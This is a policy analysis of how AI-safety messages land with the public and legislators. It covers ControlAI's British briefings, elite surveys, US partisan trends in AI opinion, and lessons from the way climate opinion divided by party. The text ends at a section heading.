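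A similar argument applies to activists. The average response is a poor measure of a message that leaves 98 people in 100 uninterested but persuades the other two to give up their weekends for years. A trial the size of the Lab's would be too small to detect that effect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a message that recruits 2% of its readers from one that recruits 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group, eight times as many as the Lab probably had. In Zeewolde, 20 people in a council building got attention that a much larger number of mildly annoyed residents might not have, although many annoyed residents also supported them.

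Others still hope to reach the public with the extinction message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes efforts by people such as Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade Research and decided that the field had enough findings but too few people explaining them. He appears in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about superhuman AI. The trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by April, which shows that the subject can hold attention, but watching a trailer takes even less commitment than signing a petition.

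The more serious objection to leading with nearer harms is that campaigners may get what they ask for and still not prevent the release of dangerous models. After Zeewolde, the Netherlands restricted data centres above 70 megawatts to two sites. This was a lasting victory, but it does nothing to stop a company releasing a dangerous model trained elsewhere. A developer refused permission in Pennsylvania can also apply in another state. People who want to slow AI development might count the delays as a gain, since training advanced models takes enormous computing power, but projects that are delayed or moved can still go ahead.

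The forum post answers that narrow harms can lead to broad laws. Its main example is Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner attributed partly to harmful online content. Her father's campaign began with what Instagram had shown her, and Britain eventually passed the Online Safety Act, which gives a regulator wide powers over how platforms operate. Ministers have since extended the Act. The post argues that campaigns on AI and children could lead to rules on testing, incident reporting and independent oversight in the same way, but calls this its "least proven claim".

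The example is encouraging, but the Act expanded to cover more kinds of online harm, as its supporters wanted. Parents who want safer chatbots and residents who want lower electricity bills have no particular reason to keep campaigning until AI companies must test whether their models can help build bioweapons, so that demand has to be in the campaign from the start. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that climate campaigners managed something similar by tying traffic pollution to long-term warming. But the same cars caused both problems, so a rule against one often helped with the other. A data centre's water use and an AI system's escape from human control have much less in common.

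The script in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) is meant to get around this by moving from current harms to catastrophic ones, and then to rules such as government testing. But Engagious measured how people reacted to the words. Nobody has yet tested whether people who hear such a message will attend a hearing on safety testing as readily as they turn up to stop a data centre.

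## What officials, experts and other elites think

Officials' own views matter most on issues that few people vote on. A member of Congress may lose their seat for defying voters on inflation, but can support or oppose an AI safety testing bill with little fear that voters will punish them. Personal conviction, party leaders and lobbyists therefore have more influence on that decision.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by the forum user lgonza, counts at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the technology ministry, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one.

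Voters still have some influence. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that American state legislators responded to both constituents and national politicians, and more strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. A small number of voters who care intensely about AI may therefore influence legislators more than the large majority who tell pollsters they want rules.

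### Well-off respondents in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, compares 1,632 elites with 6,446 other people. The elites are people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, not officials. The people in the other group have none of these three characteristics.

Elites and non-elites both took part in the study's conjoint experiment, which covered 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They compared proposals about AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation, and had either governments or technology firms write the rules. Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed to protect people rather than strengthen innovation. Among elites,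 this preference was 8.5 points weaker than among non-elites, and the preference for government over company rule-making was 8.6 points stronger.

Support for regulating AI rose with both education and income. Well-off people apparently want governments in charge, but with more attention to innovation, perhaps because managers are more likely than cleaners to gain from AI.

Some of the gap between rich and poor may be a gap between India or China and the other countries, because the elite comparison pools all seven. About 48% of Indian respondents and 35% of Chinese ones counted as having a high income, compared with 13% of Americans, so Indian and Chinese respondents probably make up a disproportionate share of the elites. The preference for safety was weakest in those two countries, and the preference for government authority was strongest in China. The comparison was also exploratory,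 meaning the researchers hadn't registered it in advance.

### Local officials and AI researchers

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose among both Republicans (43% to 68%) and Democrats (75% to 84%), so a change in the party mix of respondents can't explain the overall increase.

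Across both waves, 72% of these officials favoured rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, but only 24% thought a universal basic income would be a beneficial response to AI, and 58% disagreed. Democrats and Republicans expected fairly similar effects from AI but differed more over what to do about them.

Many officials also said they didn't know enough about AI. Hatz and colleagues found that 52% of local officials didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about it. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll of British Members of Parliament (MPs), only 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports on YouGov polling for Appraise in which MPs had even less faith in the regulators' expertise than in their own understanding. Officials who feel this unsure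 may be easier for any side to persuade than voters who have already made up their minds.

AI researchers know the technology but may have a stake in it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 120 AI researchers and 400 registered American voters about 18 risks, including lost privacy, financial instability, terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more harmful than the researchers did, and more of them wanted AI development to slow down.

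Voters and experts agreed on more than those averages suggest. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would be more harmful if they happened. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks. About 26% of voters wanted technology companies to do it, compared with 15% of experts.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues can't tell whether voters were too alarmed or experts too relaxed. It's also unclear how well the 120 experts represent their field. They were the 1.5% who took part out of 8,000 people emailed because they had published at leading machine learning conferences, and each was offered $50 for ten minutes. The true gap between experts and voters was wider than the survey suggests if experts worried about AI were keener to answer, and narrower if they were too busy to take part. AI has also changed so much since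 the survey that the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Congress wants rules but doesn't expect to pass them

Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) includes a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and "key opinion formers", conducted between February and April 2026. Asked which areas most needed more federal regulation, 51% put AI in their top three, compared with 34% for cryptocurrencies and 27% for healthcare costs. Penta is a consultancy that sells this kind of research to companies, and the figure combines the answers of people who write laws with those of people who only comment on them.

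Congressional aides also want the government involved. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 77% of aides in Republican offices and 96% in Democratic ones preferred government to private industry as the regulator of AI. The headline figure of 86% appears to be just the midpoint between the two parties. Government was preferred by 88% of aides over 30 and 94% of younger ones, so the share of all respondents must have been at least 88%. A bigger problem is that HillFaith gives no sample size. In a related report, HillFaith says that 57% of aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties.

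Senior Capitol Hill staff don't think voters care much about AI. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Only 6% put AI or data centres in the top three, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. They judged the public fairly well, since voters polled by The Argument and Cygnal also ranked AI near the bottom.

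Officials can therefore think AI badly needs regulation and still do nothing about it. In the same April survey, Punchbowl News found that 11% of senior staff thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before the next Congress took over, while 43% expected it to pass protections for children online. Staff were predicting which bills would pass, and the protections for children may have little to do with AI, so the result doesn't show that talking about children would get an AI law passed. The survey is also small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) interviewed 85 people, with a margin of error of about 11 points. If the April round was a similar size, the 6% who thought voters cared about AI were about five people. Even at that size, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 11% and 43%.

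### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

A field experiment in late 2021 tested which messages get an official's attention, which these surveys can't show. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, essentially all of them. Each office received one of six emails at random. Each email contained a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank, and it stressed either economic and technological competition or AI's social and ethical effects. All six invited the legislator to a webinar.

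*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that emails containing stories raised legislators' engagement by 34% compared with a background email, and emails containing expert information raised it by 28%. Engagement meant clicking a link, registering for a webinar or attending it. One story was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and another was about competition with China. The ethical and economic emails did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

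The percentages are relative increases, so the effects sound bigger than they are. If 10% of offices had responded to the background email, 13.4% would have responded to a story and 12.8% to expert information. With about 2,400 offices in each group, the margin of error on that 0.6-point difference would be nearly two points, so stories may have done slightly better or slightly worse than expert information.

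A click is also a long way from a vote. It shows that someone in the office was curious, quite possibly an aide. The legislators most likely to engage came from states that hadn't yet passed laws on AI and from legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, which suggests that having time to read matters as well as wanting to. And the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when an email about AI was probably more of a novelty. None of the emails appears to have mentioned extinction. (A later survey of 129 state legislators, in Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, concerns how AI becomes a partisan issue.)

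### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has put the extinction message to legislators. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026, nearly all to parliamentarians in person. About two in five were for MPs, and the rest for members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI asked each to support a statement that begins by citing warnings about "the risk of extinction from AI". By May 2026, the statement had 125 supporters.

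When García Martínez first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they told her that "nobody will add their name" to something with the word *extinction* in it. They were wrong, because legislators have signed it despite the word. This fits the finding by Broockman and colleagues that political professionals are bad at predicting which messages work.

ControlAI had no comparison group, so its results can't show that the word "extinction" made people sign. Nobody knows whether, say, 60 or 200 of the same people would have signed a statement about cyberattacks, jobs or children after an equally friendly meeting.

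The statement's wording makes it even harder to tell why someone signed. Its opening sentence says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called extinction a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. It also praises specialised AI for boosting growth and public services, warns that superintelligence would compromise national security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A Labour MP could sign it just to hold ministers to that promise, and a former defence secretary might sign because of the line about security. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, among its supporters, along with a former minister for AI who presumably already knew the subject.

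García Martínez acknowledges other influences. Sexualised deepfakes had led some parliamentarians to question existing law, AI's rapid progress made the issue feel more immediate, and constituents were sending emails. Once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, they began introducing the campaign to colleagues, who found it easier to join people they trusted. The 125 who signed therefore did not each judge an argument independently. Outside the campaign, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of future AI systems that might evade human control, and a peer cited this warning in a parliamentary question recorded by the House of Lords Library.

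Some signatories may not have had a briefing first. According to lgonza, there were a little over 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who had one and didn't already support the campaign signed afterwards. That would account for roughly 78 signatures (0.485 × 160), leaving about 47 from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. The 48.5% covers only politicians who agreed to meet, and they were probably more interested than those who didn't reply.

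The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest at winning parliamentarians' support. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, while Zero Hour gained about 45, taking about five and a half years to win 246 for its climate and nature bill. But the campaigns differ in far more than their message. Zero Hour asked parliamentarians to back a particular bill, whereas ControlAI's statement doesn't specify what the "binding regulation" would contain. Its writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

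Fewer MPs backed a more demanding request. In March 2026, 11 co-sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Not all 125 supporters would have been asked to co-sponsor it, so the lower number doesn't mean the others had lost interest.

### Do officials need a different message?

The British campaign's apparent success with politicians is hard to compare with extinction's last-place finish among the public. The public ranked extinction against other messages, while ControlAI counted how many politicians accepted one statement. The politicians also had a personal meeting in which they could raise objections. In Social Change Lab's trial, over a quarter of ordinary British adults signed a petition for AI regulation after much less attention, and many more might have signed after a similar meeting.

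Some evidence suggests that the security framing suits officials better, or at least that they prefer to use it in public. Supporters of ControlAI's campaign have compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a British politician calling for a ban on superintelligence on grounds of sovereignty and national security. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links interest in AI safety from both parties in Congress to recent cyber incidents and fears of developers losing control of their models. Politicians choose their public arguments partly to win over other people, though, so these may not be the arguments that persuaded them.

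Economic arguments may also reach officials through public discussion. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) found that public discussion of AI drew policymakers' attention only when it was about the economy. If that still holds, a campaign about jobs could influence legislators through their voters, even if the same argument didn't interest them in a meeting. The finding isn't evidence that legislators would respond by requiring safety tests.

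There is only weak evidence that officials need a different message than the public does. The one large experiment on legislators found no difference between the messages it compared, and it did not test an extinction message.

ControlAI could improve on this by choosing at random, before each meeting, whether to open with extinction or security. But 160 meetings would reveal only a very large difference, about 22 percentage points in the share who sign. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Adam Zelizer describes a way to learn more from a small legislature by testing many bills. Zelizer briefed about 75 legislators in a Southern state, with material on 16 bills, and used random assignment to measure how information about a bill changed their positions. Campaigners could do the same with several AI bills, or repeat the email experiment with messages about extinction, jobs and cyberattacks,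 with about 2,400 state legislative offices per message.

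## Party differences over AI, measured over time

If voters divided over AI by party, a Republican in Congress who supported safety testing might have to defend that position in a primary. Many polls have compared the parties' views on AI at a single point in time, but only asking the same question repeatedly can show whether those views are moving apart.

Pew Research Center has the best series of polls on party differences over AI. In all the figures below, it counts independents who lean towards a party as members of that party.

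| Answer | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| | 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |
| | 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% | Republicans +16 |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% | Democrats +13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | Republicans +1 |
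| | 2026 | 53% | 65% | Democrats +12 |

So the parties came together on concern, swapped places on the government and moved apart on companies.

### Concern

Republicans were at first more worried than Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022). The 2021 wording was slightly different, because Pew first explained what AI programs do and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". This may have changed how many people said they were concerned, but probably not the gap between the parties, since both answered the same question and the gap was almost identical two years later.

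The gap between the parties had closed by June 2025, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The survey included about 5,000 people, which gives a margin of error on the gap of a little over three points. Either party could therefore have been slightly more concerned, but a shift of 14 points is too large to be due to chance.

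Concern about AI rose by about the same amount in both parties between 2021 and 2023. It then fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by another five among Democrats. Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* puts the 2023 Republican peak at 59%.

Age may explain some of this. Young adults lean Democratic, and concern among people under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, while it fell from 61% to 56% among those aged 65 and over (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). But the largest fall in any age group was seven points, among people aged 50 to 64, so age trends alone can't explain the nine-point fall among Republicans.

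Concern among people under 30 has since reached 55%. McClain and Park break down the June 2026 results by age but not by party, so Pew's party series ends in 2025.

A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 also found little difference between the parties. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the two highest of five ratings when asked how risky AI would be for society. They describe the trends as similar to those in their 2022 survey and call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue", although the parties differ over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind.

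In the Wisconsin report's tables, the totals show that about 76% of Republicans and about 76% of Democrats called AI at least somewhat beneficial for society. The report's summary instead gives 84% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. The 84% is probably a copying error, because it is the share of Republicans who called AI at least somewhat *risky*.

AI looked nonpartisan to the Wisconsin researchers in 2022, even though Pew surveys before and after found party gaps of 13 or 14 points. Perhaps Republicans were more likely than Democrats to dislike the idea of AI in their daily lives but did not think it riskier for society. The two series do agree about 2025.

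These figures may already be out of date. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, a 24-point gap between the two parties. YouGov's question differs from Pew's and Wisconsin's, so the three gaps don't form a trend. The Wisconsin figures also count only the stronger answers and show almost no gap, so the YouGov gap probably isn't just a result of Democrats choosing stronger words. The parties may well have moved apart during 2026, and repeating the Wisconsin question could test that.

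Not every worry had divided the parties by then. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll, also from September, showing that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the past year.

### Trust in the government and in companies

The largest change in any of these series is in confidence that the government can regulate AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose by 20 points between 2024 and February 2026, while the Republican share fell by nine points, a 29-point shift in the gap between the parties. Among all adults, the share rose only from 62% to 67%.

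A nearly flat national figure, like the one in Fox's polls on the same subject, can therefore hide a lot of movement.

By March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, Republicans were already the more trusting party. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats surveyed that month trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. (The table omits this result because the question was different.) But 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, compared with a third of Republicans, so Democrats evidently still thought some governments could regulate AI.

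Views of AI companies have also split by party. Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats lost confidence in the companies while Republicans gained it, so the share of all adults with little or no confidence was 59% in both years.

The Axios Harris poll of May 2026, which scores the reputations of 100 well-known companies, found the same thing for individual companies. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

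Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of one point between the parties. It also ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republicans like AI companies more because Trump embraces them, they have less reason to like Anthropic. But Democrats might then be expected to like Anthropic more, which would have opened a gap in the other direction. The dispute may have only offset the general Republican shift towards AI companies, or most people may not have heard about it.

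More than half of Republicans still had little or no confidence in AI companies in February 2026. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that distrust of big technology companies extended across party lines in November.

### AI at work

Democrats use AI more at work than Republicans, apparently because more of them have jobs where AI is useful. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), analyses data from Gallup's panel of workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work. When Bloom and Makridis compared people with the same level of education, the difference became too small to distinguish from chance. When they also compared people in the same occupation and industry, Republicans used AI slightly more.

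Through 2025, the parties' supporters did not differ significantly in how they saw the risk of losing their jobs to AI. By the first quarter of 2026, a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened, and education and occupation didn't explain it away. Bloom and Makridis think partisans' beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than their working lives.

Other surveys suggest that Democrats are more worried than Republicans. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. That gap is 18 points, compared with 4.2 in the NBER paper, whose data come from almost the same months. Both figures could be right, because people can judge a risk similarly and still worry about it to very different degrees. In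 the Axios Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages.

The 4.2-point gap appeared in only one quarter, the first of 2026, and may close again. It may also have been growing slowly throughout 2025, when it was too small for the data to detect.

### Rules and safeguards

No pollster appears to have published party figures for the same question about safety testing in two different years. Individual polls show small party gaps on safeguards. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) cites an AI Policy Institute report in which 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails. A May 2026 Fox News poll found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial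 intelligence* reports that both parties worry more about too little regulation of chatbots than too much.

Where pollsters have repeated a question about regulation in general, support has risen. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, six points more than in December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. In October, majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. The October figures alone don't show which party accounted for most of the rise.

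The only policy series that compares the parties covers local officials rather than voters. In the two surveys by Hatz and colleagues, the gap between Democratic and Republican officials on whether the government should regulate AI fell from 32 points in 2022 to 16 in 2023. Republicans moved towards the Democratic position while a Democrat was president.

In Annenberg's spring 2026 survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This 24-point gap seems to contradict the idea that the parties differ little on AI policy, but it may also reflect views of Trump, whose government respondents were judging. A Republican who wants strict safety testing may still hesitate to say that Trump has fallen short.

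### Which party voters prefer on AI

Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 election, would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. The gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, where 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better, a difference of 65 points. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said "about the same", compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration.

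Annenberg presents this as a relative lack of polarisation, which is only half right. The gap is smaller because more people declined to pick a side. Leaving out the 22% in each party who said "about the same" makes the gap on AI

65 / (1 − 0.22) = 83 points.

The same calculation gives about 80 points for immigration and 85 for the economy. So people who saw a difference between Trump and Harris on AI were as divided by party as they were on those issues. But on AI, unlike on those issues, about a fifth of each party saw no difference between the candidates, and those people could still come to favor either side.

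Polls from September 2026 differ on which party voters prefer on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had "a significant advantage" on the issue among 1,074 likely voters. A week earlier, a New York Times/Siena poll had put Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, a lead within the margin of error (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that independents sided with Democrats on AI.

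AI was the only issue in the Siena poll on which Democrats didn't lead. They led by seven points on the economy and ten on the deficit, so Republicans did much better on AI than voters' general mood would predict. The AI result also varied widely by age, with Republicans 15 points ahead among people aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30. Rothschild points out that both parties' positions keep shifting and that Democrats had no common plan. Voters who don't know what either party intends to do will probably change their answers when the question changes slightly.

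Surveys since the midterms don't show whether party differences over AI have changed. Neither the CBS News exit polls nor the Cygnal poll that Mills covered repeats an earlier question and breaks down the answers by party. The Economist/YouGov poll (2026) asked 1,623 citizens in late November which party would better handle foreign policy, the economy, crime, and taxes and spending, but not AI.

### Does trust follow the White House?

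Americans tend to trust the federal government more when their own party runs it. If that alone explains the change, Democrats lost confidence in AI regulation and Republicans gained it because Trump replaced Joe Biden, and both will switch back when a Democrat next becomes president. The gap in trust would then have very little to do with AI.

Pew's figures on the government fit this explanation well, since Republicans were the more sceptical party under Biden and Democrats are under Trump. *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, fits it too, because the same people answered questions about both AI and the president. The results below come from this poll.

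| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is my main priority for AI | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Safety is Trump's main priority for AI | 3% | 9% | 28% |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 50% | 18% |

The parties are seven points apart on what they want and 68 points apart on the man in charge of it.

Republicans also haven't adopted the view they attribute to Trump. In the same poll, 42% of them thought Trump put innovation first, but only 18% did so themselves, so at least 24% of Republicans disagreed with what they believed his position to be. When asked about Trump's AI policy, 42% of Republicans weren't sure what they thought, although almost none were unsure about his overall performance. A clear party cue could still move those who were unsure. One may come soon, since Rothschild describes Trump raging online at "doomers" in the week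 of the poll.

Control of the White House explains changes in concern less well. Concern among Democrats rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president, and that was three-quarters of their total rise up to 2025. The fall in Republican concern could be a response to Trump's return, or it could have started earlier. Pew also asked this question in August 2024, five months before Trump took office, so a party breakdown of that survey would show which. If Republican concern had already fallen to around 50% by then, Trump's return can't be the reason.

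This explanation also fits the data on jobs poorly. Trump took office in January 2025, yet Bloom and Makridis found no party gap in perceived job risk for the rest of that year. If people pick up a fear of losing their jobs from politicians, it presumably takes longer to develop than a change in their trust in government, which can happen on inauguration day.

Views of AI companies are harder to classify as either a White House effect or partisan sorting. The gaps between the parties have widened since 2024, which matches the change of president, and the president's friendliness towards the industry could be the cause. But views of a company may not reverse when the White House changes hands. A Democrat who came to dislike OpenAI because of Trump may go on disliking it under a Democratic president, in which case the White House effect would have turned into lasting partisan sorting.

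Repeating Pew's questions after a Democrat next becomes president, which can't happen by election before January 2029, would test whether these party differences depend on who is in office. If Democrats regain confidence in the government but remain more hostile than Republicans to AI companies and more afraid for their jobs, then trust in government depends on which party holds the presidency, while the other differences are more lasting.

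Researchers could test sooner whether people trust government more on AI when their own party is in power, because Democrats have just won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. A pollster could ask people in those states how much they trust their *state* government to regulate AI, both now and a year after the new governors take office. If party control matters, trust should fall among Republicans and rise among Democrats, with no similar change in states that kept the same party. About 400 Republicans in each survey would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall, before allowing for weighting. Democrats have also won control of Congress, so it would help to ask about Congress and the president separately.

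Pollsters could test this more cheaply with a single survey, asking a random half of respondents whether they trust the federal government to regulate AI and the other half whether they trust a body of independent experts, whom Navigator Research found to be the most trusted regulators. If the partisan gap nearly disappears when the question is about experts, Democrats' new scepticism is mostly about who holds office.

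Each series in the table compares whoever belonged to each party at the time of each survey, and party membership changes. Republicans may have become less concerned because individual Republicans changed their minds, or because people who were relaxed about AI joined the party and worried people left. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could follow people who answered in both 2023 and 2025 and see whether they changed their views of AI to match their party or changed party to match their views. A gap that opened because people switched parties over AI would be much less likely to disappear under the next president, but few people can have switched for that reason yet, because AI is at the bottom of voters' priorities.

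## Why climate opinion divided by party, and whether AI shares the causes

In a 1990 Gallup poll, there was virtually no difference between Republicans and Democrats in how much they worried about global warming or five other environmental problems (Guber 2013, *A Cooling Climate for Change?*). Climate change is now one of the most partisan issues in America, so people who want both parties to support AI rules have good reason to ask why opinion divided.

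The table shows the share of each party who told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. Guber gives the 1998 figures, McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, give those for 2001 to 2010, and the latest come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
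|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | Republicans +1 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | Democrats +11 |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | Democrats +24 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | Democrats +41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | Democrats +54 |

The gap between the parties grew in bursts. More than half of its growth between 2001 and 2010 came in the last three years of that period, entirely because fewer Republicans thought warming had begun. Since then the Republican figure has hardly changed, and the gap has widened because more Democrats think warming has begun.

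Other questions show a similar change. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human pollution was the main cause of warming. In 2026, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said so. According to the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worry "a great deal" about warming grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

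The division has also been very stable. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, report a 54-point gap between the parties over whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. The gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016. In the same report, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans say the federal government does too little about climate change. That 56-point gap under Trump has changed little from 51 points under Joe Biden. But on AI, the party with more confidence in the government switched after Trump returned to office. The questions differ, but people's answers about climate policy seem to depend mostly on what they think of climate change, while their answers about AI policy still seem to depend a good deal on who is in office.

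### Following leaders, or recoiling from them

The main explanation for the climate divide is that voters took their views from party leaders and from news coverage of those leaders. McCright and Dunlap trace the leaders' split to the early 1990s. After environmentalists and climate scientists persuaded policymakers that warming was a real problem, conservative think tanks, some with money from oil and coal companies, set out to dispute the science. Republicans won Congress in 1994, and their leaders joined the effort. Journalists who wanted to report both sides gave a few doubting scientists far more attention than their evidence deserved. The public divided years after the leaders did, as we would expect if voters were following them.

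Democrats and Republicans who said they understood global warming very well were also further apart than those who did not. Among Democrats, 79% of those who said they understood it very well thought its effects had begun, compared with 62% of the rest. Among Republicans, the figures were 37% and 44%. The party gap was therefore 42 points among people who felt well informed and 18 points among everyone else, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the divide.

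This evidence is limited because people rated their own understanding, and committed partisans may just be more confident. Guber found the same pattern in 2010, but also cites a study of the 1997 debate over the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, which found that the people who knew least were the most likely to divide by party.

Conservatives' dislike of regulation surely explains part of the divide, because limiting emissions takes a lot of regulation. But conservatives disliked regulation in 1990 too, when they worried about warming as much as anyone. Their values may explain which side they took once leaders were arguing over particular policies. A general distrust of science doesn't explain the divide well either. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives doubt global warming largely because of what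 political leaders say, whereas their views on evolution are unrelated to how much political news they follow.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage going back to 1986. They found that Republicans' scepticism rose and fell with signals from party leaders, especially Democrats. On this account, many Republicans became sceptical because politicians they strongly disliked, such as Al Gore, were telling them to worry.

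The polls and news coverage can only show a correlation. Democratic leaders presumably talk most about the climate when a bill is before Congress, which is also when industry lobbies hardest against it. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment with 3,000 Americans, which supports the view that party cues cause some of the change. If they are right, Democrats could turn Republicans against AI rules by campaigning for them, even if Republican leaders say nothing.

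Climate was also part of a wider partisan division over the environment. Guber scored people's concern about six environmental problems from 0 to 18. In 1990, a liberal Democrat scored about one point higher than an otherwise similar conservative Republican. By 2010 the difference was about 4.5 points. Division over one issue can apparently spread to related issues, which is a concern for AI because many arguments about it are now also about electricity, policing or big business.

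### Four months of the Green New Deal

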